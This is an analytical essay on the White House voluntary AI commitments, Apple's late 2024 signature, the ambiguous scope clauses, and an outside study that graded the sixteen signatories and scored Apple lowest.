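# Apple's 2024 signature and the companies that never signed the White House AI commitments

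## What did companies promise the White House, and which ones signed?

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about safety, security and trustworthiness that sixteen technology companies made to President Joe Biden's administration. The companies signed in three waves between July 2023 and July 2024, with seven in the first and eight in the second. Apple was the only company in the third, a year after Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed. Some prominent developers never signed, including xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Almost no developers outside the United States signed.

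In mid-2023 the United States had no general law on AI. That May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss their responsibilities, and by July those four companies and three others had made promises to the administration. In the process, officials consulted twenty other governments, including Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the July text, describes the promises as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. In September the White House described them as a "bridge to government action", and in October Biden signed an executive order on AI that built on them.

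### The eight promises

The July and September versions list the same eight promises: two under safety, two under security and four under trust.

Safety:

1. Companies will red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, with their own staff and with outside experts.
2. They will share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.

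Security:

3. They will protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who holds them can run) against hackers and insiders.
4. They will reward outsiders who find and report flaws in their systems, through bounties, contests or prizes.

Trust:

5. They will build watermarks or records of origin that let people tell when audio or images came from AI.
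6. They will publish reports on what their significant new models can do, where those models fall short and which uses suit them.
7. They will give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. They will develop and deploy advanced AI to help with large problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats.

The full text is only about three pages long, and some promises are much more precise than others. On red-teaming, companies promised to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. On model weights, they promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. On societal risk, they "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams,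 advancing privacy and protecting children, but the text doesn't define what would count as doing so. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen companies against the text in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and ran into this problem throughout. They point out that even the red-teaming promise includes no standard for how much is enough.

Two of the promises are narrower than they look. The promise on model weights covers theft and leaks, so a company can publish its weights without breaking it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this "a gaping hole" in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Once weights are public, other people can remove the safeguards, and he noted that an uncensored version of one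 variant of Meta's Llama 2 appeared online a day after Meta released the model. The watermarking promise excludes text, which was the main output of the most powerful systems at the time. It also exempts audio that listeners can readily recognize as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

### Who signed, and when

| Wave | Date | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | July 21, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
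| Second | September 12, 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Third | July 26, 2024 | Apple |

The first seven companies all built large general-purpose models. Four were large, established technology companies, and the other three were young: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Inflection, which ran a chatbot called Pi. Four of the seven acted on the promise to share information shortly after the announcement. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety research and shared practices.

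The second wave was more varied. Nvidia designs the chips on which most large models run. Scale AI supplies training data, Palantir and Salesforce sell software to governments and businesses, and Adobe sells tools for images and design. The only two signatories based outside the United States are Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, and Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

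Promises that suited OpenAI did not obviously suit a seller of sales software, and the White House adjusted the wording in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, opens by acknowledging that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in building and using AI. Red-teamers need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The promises on red-teaming and information sharing also include a condition, absent in July, that companies will act consistently with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A company could presumably cite a confidentiality clause in a customer's contract to justify withholding information. Wang and colleagues thought the tailoring still fell short, since companies that mostly do not develop models had promised to guard model weights.

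The White House announced in one sentence that Apple "has signed onto the voluntary commitments". The sentence appears near the top of *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which is mainly a progress report on the executive order. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, called the signing a "natural outgrowth" of the AI products Apple had announced in June, in an interview for Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024).

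### Which models the promises cover

The most important change the White House made between the July and September texts was to the scope clause, which limits the promises that mention particular models. It applies to five of the eight promises, those on red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who find flaws, watermarking and public reporting. The other three, on information sharing, research into societal risk and socially useful AI, have no such limit.

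In July the clause limited the model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning the best models anyone had released. The text's examples were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The promises therefore didn't cover any model already on the market, and Tim Fist, also at CNAS, pointed out at the time that the commitments would not apply to a new system as capable as GPT-4 or less so. In September the White House changed the comparison for the second wave of companies, whose model-specific promises apply to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

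These two tests give nearly the same answer for a company at the very front, but they can give opposite answers for a company behind the leaders, as with Inflection, a first-wave signatory. In November 2023, four months after it signed, Inflection announced a new large language model, Inflection-2. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) describes it as the "second most capable LLM in the world today" and as substantially better than the company's previous model, Inflection-1. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder says his latest LLM Inflection-2 is the second best* reported that GPT-4 was in first place and that Inflection claimed to have beaten PaLM 2 and Claude 2.

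Inflection signed in July and ranked Inflection-2 second to GPT-4. The model-specific commitments in the July wording covered only models more powerful than any already released, so Inflection did not have to red-team Inflection-2 or publish a report on it. The September wording would have required both, because Inflection-2 was plainly better than Inflection-1. This is an inference from the company's own ranking, and the White House never published a ruling on the case. Inflection may well have tested the model anyway. But on a plain reading, a first-wave company could keep releasing models just behind the leader without ever triggering the model-specific half of its promises, while Cohere or Stability AI would trigger it each time they improved on their own best model.

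It is not entirely clear that the first seven companies stayed on the July wording. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" when the second wave signed, which could mean that the new clause applied to everyone. But the September text does not mention the earlier signatories or state that it replaces anything. The White House also did not specify in July 2024 which of the two clauses Apple had accepted.

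The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the day of signing, in which case the July clause covers nearly every serious new model as the technology improves. It could also refer to whatever is on the market at the time, and then the clause covers only a model that sets a new record. Most readers at the time do not seem to have worried about this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, took the clause to mean "the next generation" of models. That fits the first reading better, but a company whose model fell just short of the record would have good reason to prefer the second.

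### What signing amounted to

Neither text of the commitments has signature lines or names any company as a party, though officials and journalists speak of companies having "signed" them. The names appear in the White House's separate announcements, so a signatory is a company whose promise the White House announced. There are sixteen. The promises are not contracts, because American law generally requires each side of a contract to give something in exchange, and the government undertook nothing in return. Jones Day's law firm note *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) calls the commitments "non-binding".

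The documents set no penalty for a company that breaks its word, and they assign no agency or auditor to check compliance. Companies were to begin "immediately", but there is no deadline for creating a bounty program or having a working watermark. On the day of the first announcement, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some promises call for outside oversight without specifying who would provide it.

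The companies also did not promise to report on whether they were keeping their promises. The reports they did promise cover their models' abilities and limits, and the tests they ran on them. A company could publish a thorough report on each new model without ever disclosing whether it has a program for detecting insider threats. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met particular commitments. Wang and colleagues, looking back two years later, regard the lack of any monitoring as a basic design flaw and suggest that companies should have published an account of their actions six months after signing.

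One possible route to enforcement is consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has treated broken public promises as deception before, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned clients that failing to honor the commitments could expose a company to the same charge. But a deception case needs a promise definite enough to break, and much of this text is too vague. For example, the FTC would probably struggle to prove that a company had failed to "commit generally" to advancing privacy.

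Companies intend the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The texts contain no other terms for leaving, such as a notice period, a form of withdrawal, or a provision for a company that merges or stops building models. Wang and colleagues observe that the commitments survived when President Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, because nobody undid them.

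The White House published no criteria for an invitation, no application process and no list of the companies it had approached. A company missing from the list of signatories could therefore have refused, never been approached, or never thought to ask.

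## How and why did Apple join a year later?

Apple joined on July 26, 2024, about six weeks after it announced its first generative AI product. That announcement is the best-supported explanation for the timing, but the only evidence for it is the order of events and one remark by a White House official. Apple does not seem to have explained the timing. Neither side appears to have published the text Apple signed or said who approached whom.

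### The announcement

The White House brought in the heads of the first seven companies in July 2023 to mark their promises, but a year later it gave Apple only one sentence in its progress report on Biden's executive order. Federal agencies had just finished the tasks that the order set for its first 270 days, and most of the report listed the results, including draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models, more than 200 new hires for AI work across the government, and computing resources for over 80 research teams. The White House said only that Apple's signature was "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". It gave no reason for the signing and did not quote the company. It also called the earlier fifteen signatories "U.S." companies, although two of them are based abroad.

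*Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, a Reuters story by Ayyub and Shakil, is two short paragraphs long, attributes the news to the White House and contains no comment from Apple.

The White House announced Apple's signature on July 26, 2024, exactly 270 days after Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. The order's schedule probably determined the announcement date, and Apple could have agreed days or weeks earlier. Arguments about Apple's motives that depend on the exact day are therefore weak, though the general sequence of events is still informative.

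### From absence to signature

Android Authority's *Google, Microsoft, and more commit to AI safety at White House* (2023) called Apple "noticeably absent" from the first wave, and AppleInsider's *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House* (2023) reported that the reason was unclear. Apple was already working on generative AI. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Apple had built a framework for large language models and used it to make a chatbot called "Apple GPT" for internal use only.

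Apple took its first formal step toward the administration's AI safety work on February 8, 2024, when it joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department. The consortium had more than 200 members, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and was set up to help write guidelines on red-teaming, capability tests, risk management and watermarking. These topics overlap heavily with the White House commitments. MacRumors' *Apple Joins US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute Consortium* also cited reports that Apple was on track to spend more than $4 billion on AI servers that year and was developing a model called Ajax with 200 billion parameters.

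Later that month Apple's shareholders voted on a proposal asking management for a transparency report on the company's use of AI, including any ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with 37.5% support. Rathbones, a British investment manager that voted in favor, wrote in its case study *Apple* that this was among the highest levels of support for any proposal on a social issue in the 2024 season of American shareholder meetings. At the same meeting Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, promised to disclose more about the company's generative AI plans later in the year.

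That disclosure came on June 10, when Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. The features rewrite and summarize text, sort notifications, create images and carry out actions inside apps. Apple described the underlying models on its machine-learning research site. One has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the device, a larger one runs on Apple's servers, and separate models handle images and computer code.

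The White House announced the signature on July 26. On July 29, Apple (2024) updated that description to match a longer technical report released the same day, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). Developers were due to get a test version of the features that week. Crouse (2024) noted in *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, that Apple had postponed the public release past its usual September software update. Apple released Apple Intelligence to the public on October 28, three months after the signature (Apple, 2024).

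The technical report came out three days after the White House announcement, and public reporting is one of the eight promises. But Apple can't have built, tested and written up the models in three days. According to 9to5Mac, the report covers red-teaming and human review of the models' answers, including for harmfulness, so at least some of that work was under way before July 26. If the two are connected, it is more likely that Apple signed once it had something to show than that it produced the report because it had signed.

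### Which version of the promises Apple accepted

Of the two scope clauses, the one in the White House's September 2023 text is more likely to have applied to Apple, though no document confirms this. That text was the latest, and the White House had written it for companies joining after the first seven.

Under the July clause, the five model-specific promises apply only to models more powerful than the industry's best. Apple's on-device model is far weaker than that. VentureBeat's *iOS gets an AI upgrade* pointed out that it has 3 billion parameters, while models from OpenAI and Meta can have hundreds of billions. The server model is larger, but nothing suggests that it beat GPT-4 and every other released model overall. Apple could therefore almost certainly have launched Apple Intelligence without triggering any of the five promises.

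The September clause looks much stricter for Apple, since it covers any model more powerful than the best one the company itself has "produced". Read literally, though, it would cover only improvements on Apple's first foundation models, which the company had already produced and publicly described by July 26. The baseline is even less clear because Apple changed the models over the summer. According to its July 29 note, the published figures now reflect the versions in the technical report. Only Apple could judge whether the version that shipped in October was "overall more powerful" than the one that existed on the day of signing.

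I doubt that anyone at the White House meant this. Buchanan, the White House AI adviser, linked the signing to the June products, which would be odd if he thought the promises did not cover them. More likely, both sides expected the commitments to cover Apple Intelligence and nobody checked the clause against Apple's situation. Still, a company that wanted to read the commitments narrowly could do so in two ways.

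The three promises without a scope limit applied to Apple either way, and Apple had already met part of one. In the promise on information sharing, companies commit to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen signatories with doing this because they belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which Apple had joined more than five months before the announcement.

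### Why 2024 and not 2023?

Buchanan told Tech Brew that signing was a "natural outgrowth" of Apple's June launch and a sign of how widely the industry had accepted the commitments. He had an obvious interest in making the second claim, and the first was about another organization's motives. But the timing supports him, since Apple stayed out for a year in which it had no generative product on the market, then joined within 46 days of announcing one. Cabral (2024) made the same connection in the news report *Apple joins US programme for AI safety*, though apparently from the same timing and not from anyone at Apple.

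His remark fits more than one explanation, however. Apple may have come forward because it now had a product to vouch for, or the White House may have called Apple because the company now obviously belonged on the list. These explanations have quite different implications for how willing Apple was, and I don't see how to choose between them on the public evidence.

A related explanation is that Apple had nothing in 2023 for the promises to cover. The text partly supports this. In the September version, the red-teaming promise applies to "major public releases", the reporting promise to public releases as well, and the watermarking promise to publicly available systems. None of these would have applied to a chatbot that only Apple's employees could use. But signing in 2023 would then have required almost nothing of Apple, so the burden can't have kept the company away. The White House also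 didn't require signatories to have a flagship model of their own. In September 2023 it accepted Palantir and Scale AI, whose main businesses lay elsewhere. The lack of a product probably explains why neither side saw much point in Apple signing, but I would not claim more than that.

Reputation is harder to assess as a motive. Apple marketed Apple Intelligence as trustworthy, and its June press release promised "a new standard for privacy in AI", so a safety pledge backed by the White House would have fit the campaign well. Yet Apple does not seem to have publicized the signing, as it presumably would have if it had wanted to reassure customers. It might have cared more about officials and investors, who would hear the news anyway. At least one investor, Rathbones, was comparing Apple with the companies that had signed in July 2023. Rathbones began its argument for more disclosure by listing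 those companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. But the shareholder proposal asked for a report, not a signature, and there is no sign that the vote influenced Apple's decision.

Pressure from peers doesn't explain when Apple signed. Apple's four closest rivals had all signed in the first wave, and its absence had drawn unfavorable coverage, but that pressure existed from the first day and had no visible effect for a year. It might have made Apple more receptive once the launch came.

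The last explanation is that the coming election had made signing low-risk. Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race on July 21, five days before the announcement, and Republicans had vowed to repeal his executive order if Donald Trump won. Buchanan himself doubted that Congress would pass much in an election year. Apple was therefore making a promise with no penalties to an administration that had six months left. Events after the election suggest that a signatory could also abandon the commitments quietly. When FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep them, Inflection and Scale AI said yes, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

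I find this explanation the weakest. The promises had no penalties and no auditor in July 2023 either, so signing then would have been about as easy. Any effect the election had in making it easier was offset at least partly by a smaller benefit, since goodwill from a departing White House is worth less than goodwill from one that might last another four years. The light burden could explain why Apple had no reason to refuse, but something else must have prompted it to sign.

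### Apple's other choices

Apple could have joined several other AI safety pledges and groups around the same time, and its choices are some of the better evidence about its motives. The table compares them with those of the four large rivals that signed the White House commitments in the first wave.

| Pledge or group | Date | Apple | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
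| Frontier Model Forum | From July 2023 | Not a member at the end of 2024 | All members by May 2024 |
| AI Safety Institute consortium | February 2024 | Joined | All joined |
| Accord on election deepfakes | February 2024 | Not among the first 20 signers | All signed |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Not among the first 16 signers | All signed |
| White House commitments | July 2024 for Apple | Signed | All signed in July 2023 |
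| EU AI Pact | September 2024 | Not among the signers at launch | All but Meta signed |

In the election accord, technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive AI images and audio of candidates. *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), a statement by the media advocacy group Free Press, counts 20 companies at the start, and *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, puts the eventual total at 27. The Seoul commitments came out of an international AI summit in May 2024. In an email to the Brennan Center (2025), Google described them as committing companies to accountable governance and to openness about their approach to the safety of the most advanced models. The EU AI Pact invited companies to start meeting parts of the European Union's new AI law before they had to.

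Apple had already passed up three chances to follow its rivals, in the Forum, the election accord and the Seoul commitments, which is evidence against peer pressure as its reason for signing.

Apple's absence from the election accord and the Seoul commitments is weaker evidence against the launch explanation, because both came before June 2024. The one clear test after the launch is the EU pact, which Apple also stayed out of, so having a generative product was evidently not enough to make Apple sign every available commitment.

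Both of the efforts Apple joined were projects of the American government, while the ones it did not join were run by industry or by foreign governments. Apple may prefer to join only Washington's efforts, but two cases are too few to establish that, and each absence has another possible explanation. The election accord was aimed largely at companies that ran social networks or already offered AI generators, and in February 2024 Apple did neither. The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum are for developers of frontier models, and Apple's models were small. As with the White House list in 2023, Apple may never have been invited to join some of these.

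Apple's absence from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is harder to excuse in this way. The coalition develops a technical standard for recording where an image or audio clip came from, and the fifth White House promise includes working with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" on this problem. Wang and colleagues counted eight signatories that make models for images or audio. Six of them sat on the coalition's steering committee, but Apple, which launched an image generator in 2024, had no affiliation with it.

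## Did Apple keep the promises it signed?

By the end of 2024 Apple had published very little evidence that it was keeping its promises. Wang and colleagues, who graded all sixteen signatories, gave Apple 4 points out of 30, and no other company got fewer than 11. The score exaggerates how far behind Apple was, partly because Apple had signed only five months earlier and partly because of how the grading treated image labels. Apple has since published more about how it tests its models and announced a watermark for the images they generate. It now also relies on Google to help build those models, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for keeping some of the promises.

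### How the study graded the companies

The White House never set criteria for judging whether companies kept the promises, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each promise. The promise on public reporting, for example, became seven indicators: whether a company reports its model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, effects on societal risks and results from adversarial testing. Each indicator has a written criterion. A company passes the trust and safety indicator only if it names a trust and safety team and its documents show that the team has enough resources or authority to deal with risks.

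They used as evidence only what the companies themselves had made public by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and ran a standard query for each company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, to catch documents they had missed. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they graded the company's flagship, which for Apple meant the language models behind Apple Intelligence. Two of the four authors separately graded all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

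Wang and colleagues call that substantial agreement, which seems generous. Just over half of the final grades are passes, so two people handing out passes at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, so a difference of two or three points between companies doesn't mean much. They blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the promises.

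### The gap between the waves

Companies that signed earlier scored higher on average. The seven first-wave companies averaged 69.0%, the eight second-wave companies averaged 44.6%, and Apple, the only company in the third wave, scored 13.3%. Scores split even more sharply by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's six members at the time had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%.

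The findings on early signing and Forum membership are nearly the same, because the six Forum members are the first wave without Inflection. Inflection, the only company that signed early and stayed out of the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the second-wave average. One company isn't enough to tell whether early signing or Forum membership goes with better conduct, and the study has no other case that could separate the two.

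Forum membership also earned points directly, because Wang and colleagues credited every member with sharing safety information with other companies and with belonging to a forum that circulates sensitive information about risks. These points explain only a little of the gap. Without the two indicators, members average about 73% and the other companies about 42%.

Extra time is also a weak explanation for the difference between the first two waves, since every company in them had more than fifteen months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first-wave companies' practices were already closer to the promises before they signed. If so, the averages reflect which companies signed first more than the effect of signing.

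### What Apple got credit for

Apple earned its four points for the following:

- It belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which counted toward information sharing.
- It reported its models' capabilities, in the technical report it released in July 2024.
- It published research on AI safety, including a paper on reducing toxic output from language models.
- It published research on privacy and built Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device.

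All sixteen companies earned the consortium and capabilities points. Apple's only other points were for safety research and privacy, which most of the other companies also earned.

For 14 of Apple's 26 failures, Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence. For example, they found no list of unsuitable uses for the models, no program to detect insider threats, no discussion of the models' effects on societal risks, and no work with groups that fight child abuse. Some of these gaps were common. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, and no company met the one for helping citizens understand AI. But Apple was the only one of the sixteen companies that did not publish a list of inappropriate uses, which is surprising because a page of text can meet that indicator.

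The other 12 failures are cases where Apple had done something that fell short of the criterion:

| Promise | What Apple had done by the end of 2024 | Why it did not count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Ran manual and automatic red-teaming, with people from inside and outside the company | Did not say which risks the tests covered, or give enough detail to show a structured outside program |
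| Information sharing | Joined the consortium | No sign that members exchange sensitive information about risks there |
| Model weights | Built Private Cloud Compute | The system does not address the security of the weights |
| Bounties (two indicators) | Extended its bug bounty to Private Cloud Compute | The bounty covered the computing system and not the AI models |
| Labelling | Said it intended to mark AI images in their metadata | Gave no evidence that it had done so |
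| Reporting limitations | Discussed the weaknesses of using language models as graders | That is a general problem, not a limitation of Apple's own models |
| Reporting safety evaluations | Reported how its models responded to adversarial prompts and how harmful people found the answers | The note gives no reason |
| Reporting adversarial tests | Described its red-teaming methods | Did not publish the results |
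| Trust and safety teams | Had a Responsible AI team | Did not explain the team's resources or powers |
| Education | Taught AI in its Developer Academy | The course was not for workers in general or the wider public |

Apple probably failed the safety evaluations criterion because it requires tests for severe risks, such as help with chemical or nuclear weapons, or risks to children. Apple's note doesn't mention severe risks, and it reads like a reason to award the point. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia also published some safety evaluations and failed, and their notes do mention severe risks. A more lenient grader would have given Apple a fifth point, but would also have had to give each of those four companies a point.

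### Is the score fair to Apple?

Apple had been a signatory for a little over five months when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, which they mention in a footnote but don't adjust for. The short period matters a lot for some indicators, because a company starting from nothing could reasonably need longer than five months to set up an insider-threat program or a reliable watermark. It matters much less for the reporting indicators, which mostly required Apple to write down things it presumably already knew.

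Apple lost points mainly over the technical report it released just after signing. The study's red-teaming and reporting scores therefore largely reflect how Apple described its models when it signed, and they provide little evidence of what it did afterwards.

The four indicators on labelling AI images and audio distort the scores more. Eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced either, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points by default. Inflection got 4 of its 11 points this way. Apple made image models, so it was scored on its actual labelling and got no points.

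Leaving out the four indicators for every company gives Apple 4 of 26. Adobe, Inflection and Scale AI have 7 each, so Apple is still last, but by three points instead of seven. Dropping them is a bit harsh on Adobe, which earned its labelling points with real tools. The first wave still averages more than the second, at about 64% to 37%, and Apple scores about 15%.

The choice of what to count makes a considerable difference to how isolated Apple looks:

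| What counts | Apple | Lowest score among the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 indicators | 4 (13%) | 11 (37%): Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Without the 4 labelling indicators | 4 of 26 (15%) | 7 (27%): Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI |
| The 8 promises, weighted equally | 11% | 30%: Stability AI |
| The 5 promises limited to certain models | 1 of 19 (5%) | 8 (42%): Adobe, Inflection, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
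| The 3 promises with no such limit | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 (27%): Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI |

The counts in the table come from the individual grades that Wang and colleagues published, and the equally weighted percentages are their own.

As the last two rows show, Apple did as well as six other companies on the three promises without a scope limit. Its whole deficit comes from the five model-specific promises, which may not have covered the models Apple released in 2024.

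Wang and colleagues graded each company's flagship model, reasoning that both versions of the scope clause refer to the companies' most advanced models. They didn't use the clause to decide which indicators applied to a company. A literal reading of it would give Apple a technical defense, though the White House probably wouldn't have accepted it.

A smaller problem is that Wang and colleagues split one promise about bounties into two indicators. The White House text lets a company either set up a bounty for its AI systems or add them to a bounty it already runs. Google added generative AI to its existing program, as the promise allows, but got only one point out of two. Apple failed both indicators, so it lost two points for breaking one promise.

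Some of the published totals are also inconsistent, though Apple's is 13.3% everywhere. The text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, but the chart of individual grades gives them 47% and 40%. Palantir's detailed table matches the chart because it includes three points for securing model weights, which Palantir received by default as a company that does not build frontier models. Scale AI's detailed table matches the text. The averages by wave and by Forum membership come from the chart. Using 36.7% for both companies would make the second-wave average 42.9%, which changes nothing important.

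Palantir's default points also seem to explain why the average for model-weight security is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Wang and colleagues' overall average is 53% in the preprint's abstract, 54% in the conference proceedings, 52% in the abstract on the publisher's website, and 53.3% in the body of the paper.

None of these corrections addresses the largest limitation, which is that a zero means Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. Apple may well restrict access to its model weights, for example, since a company has good reason to protect valuable software. The signatories promised to publish information about only one of the eight commitments, the one on reporting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good security reasons to keep quiet about others.

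This defense works for model weights and insider threats but not well for reporting, where failing to publish is the breach. Apple passed one of the seven reporting indicators, while the next lowest scorers, Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI, each passed three. Even allowing for doubts about the scope clause, the evidence against Apple is strongest on reporting.

### Testing and reporting since 2024

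Apple's later publications go further on testing. In the 2025 edition of its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple wrote that before release it had assessed both its foundation models and each feature that uses them. It combined automatic grading with evaluation by people inside and outside the company, and compared its models with those of other developers. It also built test sets to see how its models handled "high-risk and sensitive content" when summarizing, answering questions and brainstorming.

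Apple's promises on red-teaming and reporting call for this sort of account, but the phrase "high-risk and sensitive content" doesn't settle the issue on which Apple lost points. It could include biological weapons and hacking, or it could mean mostly hate speech and medical advice. The study requires a company to show that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and Apple would probably fail if judged on that phrase alone.

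Apple also named two weaknesses it was working on, hallucination and prompt injection. A model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page to take control of a model that reads it. But Apple described both as risks of foundation models in general, and Wang and colleagues counted only limitations specific to a company's own model.

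In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple Intelligence had attributed a false headline to BBC News while summarizing iPhone notifications. According to the headline, Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the next month. A report on where the summarizer was likely to fail, which the sixth promise describes, would have been useful to publishers before the launch. The episode fell within the study's period but couldn't affect Apple's score, because Wang and colleagues did not use press reports or complaints.

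Apple has been more forthcoming about what its models can do. Apple said its 2025 overview for researchers covered the models' design, training data and training methods, and compared them with similar models. In a June 2026 post on its third generation of models, Apple described how one of them loads only the parts needed for a given request into the device's memory. That is useful to engineers, but Apple had already received its one reporting point for this kind of information.

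Apple was less reliable when describing capabilities to customers. It advertised an upgraded Siri in June 2024 and then repeatedly postponed the features. AI Central's *Apple's AI Reboot* (2026), a newsletter issue, reports that Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action by iPhone buyers, and that a court gave the settlement preliminary approval on May 5, 2026. Apple denied wrongdoing. The buyers sued over advertising, not the White House commitments, but the case shows what can happen when a company makes a specific claim to paying customers. Apple has faced nothing comparable over its missing list of inappropriate uses.

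On bounties and education, the 2025 report describes activities that come close to the promises without clearly meeting them. Apple said it used feedback from users and developers to improve its features, but that is not the same as rewarding outsiders who find flaws. It also produced guidelines and teaching materials to help developers build safe AI into their apps. Wang and colleagues had given Apple no credit for the Developer Academy because it did not serve workers or the general public, and they would presumably object to the developer materials for the same reason.

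Privacy was one of Apple's strong points in 2024 and still is. AppleInsider described the 2025 models as trained without users' texts or photos, though also without their permission. For the 2026 models, Apple promised that its servers would use personal data only to carry out the immediate request and said outside experts could verify this at any time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). The White House did not ask for similar outside checks on safety, and Apple doesn't appear to have volunteered them.

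### Labelling images

The clearest improvement is in labelling. Apple's image generator, Image Playground, will watermark its pictures with SynthID, according to Mynavi News' *Apple、Gemini技術を採用した次世代「Apple Intelligence」発表 主要OSにAIを深く統合* (2026), a Japanese report on Apple's June announcement. SynthID is Google's system for watermarking AI content and detecting the marks. Apple planned to release the new version publicly in autumn 2026. In the study, Google passed the indicators for watermarking and for a detection tool because of SynthID, so Apple would probably pass at least the indicator for watermarking images.

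The timing suggests that Apple was responding to a change in its own product. *iOS 27｜新一代Apple Intelligence登場 一文睇清Siri AI升級功能！*, a report on the launch in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, notes that Image Playground can create realistic pictures for the first time. The White House promise exempts images that people can readily distinguish from reality. Apple could therefore have argued that its older pictures, which were not photorealistic, needed no watermark, although the promise to work with other companies on standards would still have applied. If that reading is right, some of the zeros Apple got for labelling in 2024 were for things it had not promised to do.

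It is unclear whether Apple's watermark identifies the service or model that made the content, as the White House text says a label should. A mark that shows only that a picture came from AI would fall short. It is also unclear whether the watermark covers the expressive speech that Apple's newest models can generate. Siri's own voice falls under the exemption for AI assistants, but speech that imitates a real person would not.

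### Who answers for a model built with Google?

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration, and in June Apple presented the first models from it. *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27* (2026), a blog post that collects statements about the launch, quotes Apple's description of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". They range from models that run on a phone to models that need a data center.

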